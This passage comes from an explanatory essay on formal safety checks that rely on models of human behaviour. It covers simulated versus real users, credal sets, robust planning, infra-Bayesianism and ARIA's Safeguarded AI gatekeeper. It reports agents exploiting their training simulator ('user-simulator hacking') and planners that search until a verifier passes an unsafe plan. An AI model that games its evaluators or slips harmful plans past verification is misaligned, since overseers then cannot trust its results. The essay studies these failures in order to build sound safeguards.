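Sunberg and Kochenderfer then gave the planners wrong assumptions about how the traits were correlated. Some planners treated the traits as unrelated, so that a fast driver was no more likely than anyone else to follow closely. Others treated them as perfectly correlated, so that a single number for aggressiveness determined all eight traits. Performance did not fall abruptly when the true correlation differed from the assumed one, which is evidence that some errors in a human model do not ruin a plan. It probably helped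 that each individual trait stayed within the range the planner expected and that the planner could correct its estimates as it drove.

Performance fell significantly when real traits varied more than the planner assumed. In the test with the widest range, drivers' preferred gap to the car in front varied from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planner assumed 1 to 2 seconds. A planner that assumed more variety than there was did about as well as one with the right range. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that designers should assume a wide range of human behaviour. However, their simulated drivers came from standard traffic formulas, and assuming too much variety does less harm when it covers eight known traits than when it covers everything people might do.

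### How far simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared the same customer-service agent's results with simulated and real people. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people. The simulated conversations also differed greatly from the real ones. For example, 49.0% of turns by one simulator, GPT-4o, were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's turns.

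Such differences are hard to correct. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for another simulator, GPT-5-mini, based on their findings. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but in a small test on 50 tasks its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. (Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another.) More capable models are not reliably better at simulating people. *OdysSim* (2026) used the same index and found Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4 among the weakest at behaving like customers, which is consistent with their training as agreeable assistants. A much smaller model built to simulate people came close to real users in how it reacted to the agent.

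Some of the errors make the agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in 18 retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent never completed in five runs with a simulated user to tasks that it always completed, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The average with American participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the gaps were larger at some levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

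Part of the surprise on the hardest tasks is probably the optimizer's curse in reverse. When the agent failed a task five times out of five, that was partly bad luck, and on average it would do better in further runs even with the same simulator. But luck can't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent completed about 68% of all retail tasks with this simulator, so further runs would, if anything, have raised the 60% rate.

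The size of the error also depended on the customer. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A human model that is roughly right on average can be badly wrong about the group a particular plan depends on.

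Real people can be more helpful to an AI agent than simulated users, as well as less. In *UserRL* (2025), five doctoral students in computer science took the user's place in two guessing games and were asked to judge an agent's questions and answers without revealing the solution. The agents tended to do better with the students than with simulated users, because the students sometimes let slip a hint. With so few participants, all computer scientists playing games, the result is weak evidence about how customers behave.

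Zhou, Seshadri and their colleagues tested agents that had not trained against the simulators in these studies. The results therefore show that the models of people were wrong and that their errors changed the measured success rates, but they cannot show whether an optimiser would exploit those errors.

### Training against simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user each one practised with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model, fine-tuned on what real users wrote in a large collection of conversations with chatbots. After each practice conversation, two other language models scored the assistant, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to raise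 its score.

Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each turn. The table compares their choices with scores out of 100 from two simulators. The second simulator was built from a later set of human conversations, and neither assistant had trained with it.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the unfamiliar simulator based on human data | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
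| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the simulated score by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people (the 95% confidence interval for the 50.6% runs from 46.5% to 54.9%). Training therefore widened the gap between the simulation and reality, although the assistant did not get worse.

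The role-player also gave the two trained assistants nearly the same score, 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred the second to the first 57.3% of the time, so its score no longer indicated which assistant people would prefer. The unfamiliar simulator based on human data ranked the assistants correctly, but it also gave the role-player's assistant a 12-point gain that people did not notice. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain because simulated scores and human preferences are different measures, and the simulated conversations covered more than writing.

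The same language models scored all the assistants, so even if the assistants learned to please these judges and not the simulated users, that would not explain why one simulator produced a better assistant than another. Suh and colleagues suggest that the role-player taught its assistant to handle a narrow range of tidy, cooperative behaviour. Giving the role-player varied personalities and real opening messages helped somewhat on a benchmark of real users' requests. Running the role-player on a stronger language model brought no significant gain, whereas fine-tuning a larger model on human data did.

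The clearest sign of an optimiser moving towards a simulator's quirks comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained customer-service agents on tasks that counted as successful only if the final state of a database exactly matched the target. No language model judged the result, so the agent could not gain by flattering a judge. In one experiment, two copies of an agent practised with the same simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was set to use more random wording with one copy than with the other. The copy with the more predictable user earned higher rewards, and did so sooner.

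When the researchers tested that agent with a different simulated user, GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply, while its score with the original simulator stayed high. The agent that practised with the more varied user scored lower in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

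This is close to the test needed for the selection argument, because the simulator stays fixed while optimisation continues, and past some point further optimisation makes results elsewhere worse. *LOGIGEN* calls this user-simulator hacking and suggests that the agent may have learned phrasings that draw extra hints out of the simulated user, though this mechanism is inferred from the curves. More importantly, GPT-4.1 is not a person, so although the agent certainly became specialised to one simulator, it is unknown whether it also became worse with people.

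*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that training agents with more difficult users does not always make them better at handling such users. On one benchmark, small agents trained with weak users, who leave more for the agent to find out, did no better with weak users in testing than agents without that training. Their performance fell less between ideal and weak users only because they did worse with ideal users.

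Testing agents with many simulated users is another partial solution. *MIMESIS* (2026) evaluates its trained agents with nine, but warns that simulators from different model families may share biases and that transfer to people "remains untested". For example, if all nine are more patient than real people, an agent that relies on patience will do well with every one.

### The missing test of a safety check

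None of these experiments tested a formal safety check based on a human model. They measured points, arrivals, preferences or completed tasks, and a fall in any of these need not involve harm. To test such a check, researchers would give planners of different strengths the same human model and the same limit on some harm, have a verifier certify the plans, and then carry out the certified plans with real people. If stronger planners broke the limit more often, that would be direct evidence of the problem.

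The exact database tests in the customer-service experiments are formal, but they check the outcome after the conversation ends, so they don't bound the probability of a bad outcome in advance. Their results can also differ from users' judgments. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic test had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that had passed.

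Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation also included a more useful kind of safety rule, although they were not testing it. At every step, the program removed any action that would leave the car unable to stop in time if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked as hard as physically possible, and any lane change that would lead to a crash. The braking rule relies on the physical limits of the car ahead rather than a prediction of what its driver will do, so it applied equally to planners with good and bad models of the driver's traits. The simulation had no crashes, but the simulated drivers also followed formulas that rule out collisions. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the rule would perform among real drivers, who sometimes run into the car in front.

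## Checking a plan against every model in a credal set

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, each of which the developers treat as possible. A plan passes only if it meets the specification under every distribution in the set. This is a compromise between relying on a single prediction and guarding against anything physically possible, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer's braking rule did for the vehicle ahead. A safety check for an electricity grid can't guard against everything people could do, because some possible action would nearly always cause a disaster, and every plan would fail.

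In the grid example, the developers might replace the response probability of 0.95 with a range from 0.75 to 0.98, without saying that any value in the range is more likely than another. If households respond with probability p, the risk of a blackout under plan B, which asks them to cut their demand, is

0.2% × p + 10% × (1 − p) = 10% − 9.8% × p

This comes to 0.396% at p = 0.98 and 2.65% at p = 0.75. The verifier uses the higher figure, so plan B fails the 1% limit. Plan A still passes because it runs the reserve plant and does not depend on households. The planner therefore has to choose plan A, even though it costs more.

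The highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an event is the event's upper probability, and the lowest is its lower probability. Upper and lower expectations are the same thing for quantities such as cost. If C is the credal set, the safety check is

max over P in C of P(harm under the plan) ≤ limit

Developers usually make the set closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so it contains a model that gives the highest risk. A convex set contains every weighted mixture of its members. The risk under a mixture lies between the risks under the models being mixed, so adding mixtures never changes the worst case, and the verifier need only check the corners of the set. Here the corners are 0.75 and 0.98. Plan B would pass if the lower corner were at least about 0.918.

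### Origins in statistics and economics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces such sets with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

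A set of distributions does fit these choices. Suppose the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and each bet pays one dollar and is judged by its lowest expected winnings. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 of a dollar, and a bet on blue is worth nothing. A bet on "not red" is worth 2/3 of a dollar, and a bet on "not blue" is worth 1/3. Choosing the option with the best worst case is called the maxmin rule, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms about rational preference in 1989. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of imprecise probability in a 1991 book, with lower expectations as its basic quantity.

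The safety check uses only the worst-case part of this decision rule. It checks each plan's worst case to determine which plans are allowed, and the planner then picks the lowest-cost plan among them.

### Mixing known and unknown probabilities

Engineers who verify software often use nondeterminism, which means listing several possible behaviours without probabilities and checking that each is acceptable. For households, the list would be "they respond" and "they don't respond", and plan B's worst case would be 10%. This ignores everything the operator knows about how often people respond. Using a single probability, on the other hand, assumes more knowledge than anyone has.

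Credal sets include both as special cases. A set with one member is an ordinary probability model, and a set containing every distribution over the listed behaviours is pure nondeterminism. Between them are models that use probabilities where the evidence supports them. Suppose weather records give a 30% chance of a very cold evening. On very cold evenings the response probability is somewhere between 0.75 and 0.90, and on other evenings it is between 0.93 and 0.98. Plan B's worst case is then

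0.3 × 2.65% + 0.7 × 0.886% = 1.42%

The plan still fails, but by much less than when one range had to cover all evenings.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David "davidad" Dalrymple's early draft of the ideas behind ARIA's programme, calls convex sets of distributions the canonical way to combine the two kinds of choice. A step of either kind followed by a step of the other gives another convex set of distributions, so modellers can build a large model from small pieces and apply the same check to the result. Dalrymple also notes that researchers have rediscovered variants of the theory many times under different names, which makes the literature confusing.

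### The guarantee

The case for the defence rests on a very short proof. Let M(plan) be the probability of harm that a model M gives to a plan, and let M* be the true model, which gives the real probability of harm for each plan. Suppose that M* belongs to the credal set C. Then for every plan that passes,

M*(plan) ≤ max over M in C of M(plan) ≤ limit

The first inequality holds because the verifier takes the maximum over a set of models that includes M*. The second is the condition a plan must meet to pass.

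The proof holds regardless of how the planner found the plan. The planner could have compared three plans or a trillion, or even looked for plans that barely pass. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the planner almost always found an unsafe plan that the verifier had let through. But when the set contains the true model, no unsafe plan passes, so the planner cannot find one by searching more.

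A slightly weaker condition is enough. The set must contain a model that assigns the chosen plan at least as much risk as it really has, but that model can be wrong about other things. If some model in the set gives every event under the plan a probability within ε of the true one, the real risk is at most the limit plus ε. Over many steps, however, small errors add up, as they did for a single model.

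If a plan passes the check but then causes too much harm, one of three things must have gone wrong. The verifier may have miscalculated. The specification may have left out the relevant harm, for instance by counting blackouts but not people who sit in freezing homes to prevent them, in which case the plan can stay within the limit on blackouts and still do harm. Otherwise, the set of models did not cover how people behave under this plan.

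Suppose the developers had chosen a range of 0.93 to 0.98. Plan B would pass, with a worst-case risk of 0.886%. But if the true probability is 0.80, the real risk is still 2.16%. Because the range excludes the true value, it gives no more protection than the single estimate of 0.95 did.

Sets built from data give a weaker guarantee. An exercise in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is to show that the probability of the chosen plan doing at least as well as its computed worst case is at least as high as the probability that the set contains the truth. If a method captures the truth 95% of the time, the guarantee therefore holds at least 95% of the time, even though the planner used the same set to choose its plan. But the 95% has to apply to the set as a whole. If an operator made a separate 95% range for each of 200 districts, about ten ranges would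 miss the true value, and the planner would tend to favour any that missed on the optimistic side.

A comment under davidad's post describes a similar hope for handling hostile planners. For any plan with a hidden harmful effect, some model in the set would predict the harm, so the plan would fail. The commenter adds that this depends heavily on the assumption that a set can be wide enough to catch such plans and still let useful ones pass, and that if the idea is sound, there should be a small example of it working. The grid is a trivial example, since plan A passes and plan B fails, but its set contains only one unknown number and its planner has only two options.

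### Why not average over the models?

A Bayesian alternative is to give each model a weight and compute the average risk. Suppose the operator gives 90% of the weight to a response probability of 0.95 and 10% to 0.80. The average response probability is 0.935, which puts plan B's risk at 0.84%, within the limit. But if the true probability is 0.80, plan B exceeds the limit even though the operator included that model in the average.

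Averaging is also easier for a planner to exploit. Suppose the verifier averages over 200 models with equal weights. A plan that is certain to cause disaster in one of them and is harmless in the rest has an average risk of 0.5%, which is within the limit. A planner with many options can look for plans whose dangers show up in only a few models. Under the worst-case check, any one of those models is enough to block the plan.

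Because a plan must pass under every model, a good plan can be rejected because of one eccentric model. If the weights matched how often each model was correct, the average would be the right measure of risk, and insisting on the worst case would be needlessly cautious. Weather records could support such weights, but it is hard to see where the weights would come from for a request that nobody has ever sent to households.

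In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add that Bayesian methods can become confidently wrong when none of their models is true. Credal sets only partly avoid this problem, because their guarantee also fails when the truth is outside the set. But a set can include behaviour that nobody has described in detail. For example, a range of 0.75 to 0.98 covers households whose response probability varies within that range from night to night for unknown reasons, provided that the check allows it to vary.

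### Plans with many steps

Whether the probability may move matters as soon as a plan has more than one step. Suppose the system sends two requests in an evening. If households respond to the first, it switches off the reserve plant, and there is a blackout if they then ignore the second. If the response probability has the same value p both times, the risk is p × (1 − p), which within the range is highest at p = 0.75:

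0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

If the probability may change between the requests, the worst case is a high value followed by a low one:

0.98 × 0.25 = 0.245

With a limit of 20%, the plan would pass the first check and fail the second.

The standard tool for such problems is the robust Markov decision process, which has a set of distributions over the next situation, P(s, a), for each situation s and action a instead of just one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the best reward a planner can guarantee from each situation, V(s), satisfies a robust form of the Bellman equation. With discounting, it is

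V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. The planner picks the best action on the assumption that the distribution will then be the worst one in the set for that action. To check the risk of a given plan, the verifier can leave out the choice of action, the rewards and the discounting:

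W(s) = max over p in P(s, plan(s)) of Σ p(s′) × W(s′)

W(s) is the worst-case probability of harm starting from state s. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the plan has ended safely, and the verifier works backwards from these values. In the example, W is 0.25 after a response to the first request and 0 if there was no response. At the start of the evening, W is therefore 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.245, which is the worst-case figure when the probability may change.

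The equation gives this figure and not 0.1875 because it assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case at one step places no restriction on the worst case at any other. The name comes from the fact that if two unknown numbers can each take any value in their own range, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. If the two numbers must be equal, the pairs form only its diagonal. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a sort of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

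For people, a probability that can change between requests is often more accurate than a fixed one, because they get tired of requests, talk to each other and change their minds. In the earlier example, every request made the next response less likely, which would break a guarantee that assumed a constant probability. But letting the probability jump from 0.98 to 0.75 within an evening probably allows too much change. If it can change by at most 0.05 between requests, the worst case is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The verifier can handle this limit by recording the last probability as part of the situation, which makes the model larger.

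Rectangularity also affects how much a planner can gain by learning about people. An example from Grand-Clément carries over to household requests. The operator can send a message about money or one about the climate. Exactly one of them works, and nobody knows which. If the working message never changes, the operator can toss a coin to choose the first message, see whether people respond, and from then on send the one that works. The expected number of responses over ten requests is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. If the worst case can change at every request, past responses are useless as evidence, and the best plan is to toss a coin every time.

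| When the worst case settles which message works | Expected responses to ten requests that the best plan can guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Once, before the first request | 9.5 |
| Afresh for each request, before the coin toss | 5 |
| Afresh for each request, after the coin toss | 0 |

In the last row, the set treats each message separately, so it includes the possibility that neither works, even though the operator knows that at least one does.

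The main reason to accept this pessimism is that the alternatives are harder to compute. With rectangular sets, finding the worst case splits into a small separate problem for each situation and action (*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, 2026). Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, for some common sets, this takes only about log(N/ε) times as much computation as the ordinary problem, where N is the number of steps and ε the accuracy required. If each set is a list of K distributions, it takes K times as much.

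Without rectangularity, even checking a single given plan can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every case. Grand-Clément proves this by linking the check to a classic hard problem, deciding whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once before returning to its start. The worst-case model is the one that keeps the system away from its starting point for as long as possible, and it reaches a certain value only if such a route exists. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the usual Bellman methods, which apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge, are not available for these sets. This need not matter in small cases. When there is one unknown number, as in the example with two requests, the verifier can try values across the whole range.

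A common shortcut is to solve the rectangular version instead. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that the worst case over changing probabilities is always at least as bad as the worst case over fixed ones, so the shortcut may reject a safe plan but will never pass one that the exact check would reject. They also prove that the two versions give the same answer if the unknown probabilities are separate for each situation and action and the planner maximises discounted reward over an unlimited horizon. The answers differ in the household example because one unknown number applies to two different situations.

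### When learning more widens the range

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. Observations can then widen the range of probabilities, an effect known as dilation, although one would expect them to narrow it.

The two messages are an example. Before the coin toss, the probability of a response is exactly 1/2, because whichever message works has an even chance of being sent. Once the operator learns that the message about money went out, the probability of a response becomes the probability that this message is the one that works. The operator knows nothing about that, so the range is 0 to 1. The range would be the same if the other message had gone out, so the operator knows before the toss that learning the result will replace a precise probability with total ignorance.

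Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members agree about the coin but not about the messages. When they learn the result, each member updates sensibly, and their earlier disagreement begins to matter. On this view, the precise 1/2 reflected the symmetry of the coin rather than much knowledge about households.

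Dilation can make a planner inconsistent over time. Suppose that a failure to respond costs 10, and that the operator can avoid this by starting the reserve plant for 6 after seeing which message went out. Before the operator sees the message, waiting has an expected cost of exactly 5, so the best plan is to wait in either case. But once it knows the message, the worst-case cost of waiting is 10, so whichever message it sees, it abandons its plan and starts the plant, paying 6 instead of an expected 5. It would have been better off not looking, although in ordinary probability theory free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

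Judging decisions one at a time causes a similar problem. If the operator sends the message about money to half the households and the one about the climate to the other half, exactly half respond. A worst-case check of either mailing on its own would assume no responses. A verifier should therefore check whole plans, including what the system will do after each possible observation.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible solutions, changing the updating rule and restricting which sets are reasonable. Rectangularity restricts the set, and it does remove the inconsistency. A rectangular set would allow from the beginning for the possibility that both messages fail. Waiting would then have a worst-case cost of 10 even before the coin toss, so the operator would consistently plan to start the plant, always at a cost of 6.

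A very wide credal set can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. If the probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, it still can be after any amount of ordinary evidence, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and only moves the values between them. A slightly narrower range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, does respond to evidence. Evidence that is 100 times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false raises the lower end to 0.50.

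### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose models can't fully describe the world. It starts from credal sets and takes the other way out of the inconsistency, by changing the update. In the version that Aryal and colleagues implemented, each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and evaluates a quantity f as

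λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An ordinary credal set is the special case with λ = 1 and b = 0 throughout. After an observation, Bayes' rule discards the possibilities that the observation rules out, whereas the infra-Bayesian update adds their value to the offset b, so they still count.

In the message example, let x be the probability that the message about money is the one that works, and suppose the coin chose it. This had a probability of 1/2. Under the original plan of waiting, the expected cost of the branch that did not happen was 1/2 × 10 × x = 5x, and this becomes the offset. The operator now compares

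waiting: 1/2 × 10 × (1 − x) + 5x = 5

starting the plant: 1/2 × 6 + 5x = 3 + 5x, which can be as high as 8

Waiting still has the better worst case, so the operator keeps to its plan. The full update also rescales the results, which doesn't change their order. The offset preserves the information that the two branches can't both go badly.

This makes decisions consistent, but the operator still cannot conclude that it is safe now. Once the message is known, the probability that nobody responds could be anything up to 1. That is acceptable only if the specification limits the risk as seen from the start of the plan. Developers therefore have to decide whether they mean that or a limit that holds at every moment.

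Infra-Bayesian models can also depend on an agent's whole policy, not only its actions, which makes them suitable for modelling people who respond to what they expect a system to do. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous vehicle's driving style. They tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which one box visibly contains $1,000 and a closed box contains $1 million only if an accurate predictor expected the agent to leave the first box behind. The agent took only the closed box, which earns the most on average. In a separate test with unknown probabilities, its worst-case performance was better than a Bayesian agent's. This first working prototype handles only problems with a few outcomes and a situation that doesn't change, so it is much simpler than a world model of a city or a grid.

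Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how an agent learns when it begins with many candidate models, each of which assigns every decision a credal set, or set of probability distributions over outcomes. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of a household robot's movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot's earlier actions. A candidate counts as true if the real probabilities always stay within its sets, so several candidates can be true at once, some more informative than others.

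They compare the agent's total reward with what it could have guaranteed if it had known a true model from the start. In a problem repeated in episodes, the average shortfall per episode under their method shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T episodes, apart from slowly growing factors. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many episodes, compared with eight under the best earlier result. The method is not computationally efficient, and they don't settle whether an efficient one can match it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which covers a simpler setting where the situation doesn't change, ends with a similar question about efficiency. These results limit the total shortfall in reward, not the probability of harm in any one episode, so an agent that learns this way could still cause accidents while it finds out which of its models of people are true.

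## How guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme represent people

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture in 2022, was the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and wrote the plan that launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. All three documents allow for sets of world models but contain very little about how such a set should describe people. Most of the theoretical work ARIA has funded concerns the mathematics.

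### The Open Agency Architecture

The Open Agency Architecture separates learning about the world from planning and acting in it. AI services turn existing science into a formal world model, which people review piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code. A planner then uses reinforcement learning to find a plan that does well in the model. The model leaves some questions open without assigning them probabilities, so it is, in davidad's words, "a large class of world models".

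The simulator in this design looks for the answers to the open questions that are worst for the current plan, whereas an ordinary simulator would draw answers at random. It then shows the planner the result. This resembles adversarial training, in which a system is trained on inputs chosen to make it fail, but the simulator must also prove that no other answers are worse. It does this with branch and bound, a method that splits a range of possibilities into parts and computes a limit on the risk in each.

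In the earlier plan with two requests in an evening, the risk of a blackout is p × (1 − p) if the response probability p is the same both times. As before, p is between 0.75 and 0.98, and the specification allows a risk of 20%. If p is in any part of that range, from a to b, the risk is at most b × (1 − a).

| Part of the range | Upper bound on the risk |
| --- | --- |
| 0.75 to 0.98 | 24.5% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 20.0% |
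| 0.80 to 0.98 | 19.6% |

The bound for the whole range is too high to show that the plan is within the limit, so the program splits the range. If it splits at 0.80, the bounds for both parts are within the limit and the plan passes. A program that halves any part whose bound is still too high needs three splits to reach the same conclusion. An AI system that is good at guessing where to split therefore saves computation. But even a hostile one could not get an unsafe plan approved, because the program computes a bound for every part.

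The proof covers only the possibilities in the model. To check the model, some of the AI services would generate sequences of events that it allows but people would find very surprising. This is a good way to find a model that allows too much, but it is much less useful for finding behaviour the model leaves out, such as households that stop responding after the fifth request, because the services generate only what the model allows.

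The whole design depends on what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that people can build a model that is both accurate enough about the dynamics that matter and fully understandable to a group of people. If the hypothesis is false, he expects this to become apparent before anyone deploys the system, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems too optimistic for human models, because a model can pass every test against past records while ignoring that people grow tired of requests.

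Kolly and Segerie explain the design at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. In their restatement, the hypothesis requires a set of models large enough that reality is not too far from the set. They find it unclear how much of human civilisation the model would have to simulate, and they knew of no earlier infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. They note that infra-Bayesianism helps with known possibilities that are hard to assign probabilities to, but not with possibilities nobody has thought of. Dalrymple expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which a commenter on the post found very implausible.

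### Listing what each person might do

An earlier paper on formal verification, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also discussed systems that share control with people, such as semi-autonomous cars. It argued that verifying these systems requires guarantees about how accurately models predict human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, call it dubious to assume that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a program that predicted people that well would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

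They suggest using nondeterminism, which makes the model less precise but keeps it interpretable. The world model lists possible behaviours for each person, and these behaviours may involve chance. The verifier then has to confirm that the plan is safe for every combination of behaviours, taking one from each person's list. They make this suggestion in one sentence and a footnote, and don't explain how a developer should decide which behaviours to list.

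That choice can determine whether a plan passes. Suppose a grid has 1,000 households and will black out if fewer than 700 respond to a request. If each household's list contains only "responds" and "ignores the request", one of the profiles has all 1,000 ignoring it, and the plan fails. If the list instead contains every response probability from 0.75 upwards, the worst profile puts every household at 0.75. On average 750 then respond, and the chance that fewer than 700 do is below 0.1%, provided that the households decide independently.

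People may well not respond independently. If a rumour that the request is a scam lowers everyone's response probability to 0.60, a blackout is almost certain. A developer could add the rumour to the model as a further possibility, but would have to think of it first. Listing the possible behaviours of each person does not by itself cover how people behave as a group.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that the model of people will be weaker than the rest of the world model. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. A level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 models are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 models have been proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the plan must be safe in every possible world. A single system can mix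 levels. Its developers might apply level 5 to the sensors, but they could not apply it to social phenomena.

Allowing mixed levels is sensible, but a guarantee is only as reliable as the least reliable part it depends on. A level 4 model of every transformer and cable would do a lot to support a guarantee for a plan that runs a reserve plant, but little for one that avoids blackouts only if households cooperate. A planner could therefore prefer plans whose safety depends on the engineered parts, with people's behaviour affecting only the cost.

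Guaranteed safe AI does not require a credal set either. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and they discuss learning such a distribution from data in more detail than they discuss nondeterminism. A verifier that averages over a distribution can still pass a plan that is disastrous in a few of the models.

They answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If a system can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reasonably answers the claim that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. But the system's accurate model might be a neural network that no auditor can read, which is the trade-off they had just described. The argument also doesn't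 cover a planner that understands people poorly and finds an unsafe plan just by comparing very many candidates.

### ARIA's first thesis

ARIA calls the founding document of a programme its thesis. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI-based workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed limits on risk. The guarantee has the same form as the check against a credal set:

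for every condition C in I: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p%

Here I is an infinite family of plausible conditions in which the system might start operating.

In the thesis, Dalrymple calls for a single framework for both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. He includes Knightian uncertainty because some sets of possibilities have no probability distribution, and there isn't even a natural way to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. He gives no example, but the ways people might react to a new kind of request seem a good one. For the mathematics, he points to convex sets of distributions and Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism.

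People also have to audit the models, since every later proof assumes that they correctly describe what might happen. The modelling language must therefore be readable by people. In Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow, the AI systems that help to write the models are limited to roughly human level, while those that search for proofs and control the deployed system may be far beyond it. This keeps the most capable systems from writing the models, but it also means that the planner might come to know things about people that neither the auditors nor their AI assistants know.

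David Dalrymple (davidad) discusses a similar problem in physics in a reply under the Open Agency Architecture post. He accepts that an AI might work out that the real dynamics differ from the best human theory, and that developers would have to patch such holes in the model. He expects few of them, because even a very powerful reasoner could not determine most unknown physics from existing data. It is doubtful whether this carries over to people, because records of human behaviour are vast and contain many regularities that no scientist has written down. An AI could probably learn a lot from them that is missing from the audited model.

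The thesis then lists criteria for early applications, and two of them count against anything that depends heavily on human behaviour. The subject should be "known in principle", so the main difficulty must not be a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements, and it is better if "there's just a lot of moving parts". But there is no agreed model of how people make decisions, as Ho and Griffiths reported. The subject should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences at the start don't greatly change the outcome.

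Yet many of the applications Dalrymple was considering involve people, including forecasting electricity demand, controlling robots in human environments, running clinical trials and predicting how an epidemic would respond to different interventions. In one of his examples, a model of an epidemic has to be connected to a model of a power grid because a lockdown changes when people use electricity.

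Some of these could still meet the criteria. The total demand of a million households on an ordinary Tuesday is fairly predictable, and grid operators already forecast it. How those households would respond to a new kind of request is much less predictable, and a planner searching for savings may well send one. An application can therefore look suitable when ARIA selects it and become unsuitable once the planner starts proposing new kinds of plan.

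Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can contain hard-to-notice bias in its numbers and structure. A human auditor who shares the modeller's assumptions about how people behave would probably miss this bias too.

### The change of direction

Dalrymple's plan had three areas: tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning area. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no suitable team. He now favoured the example of a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure that communicates over the internet.

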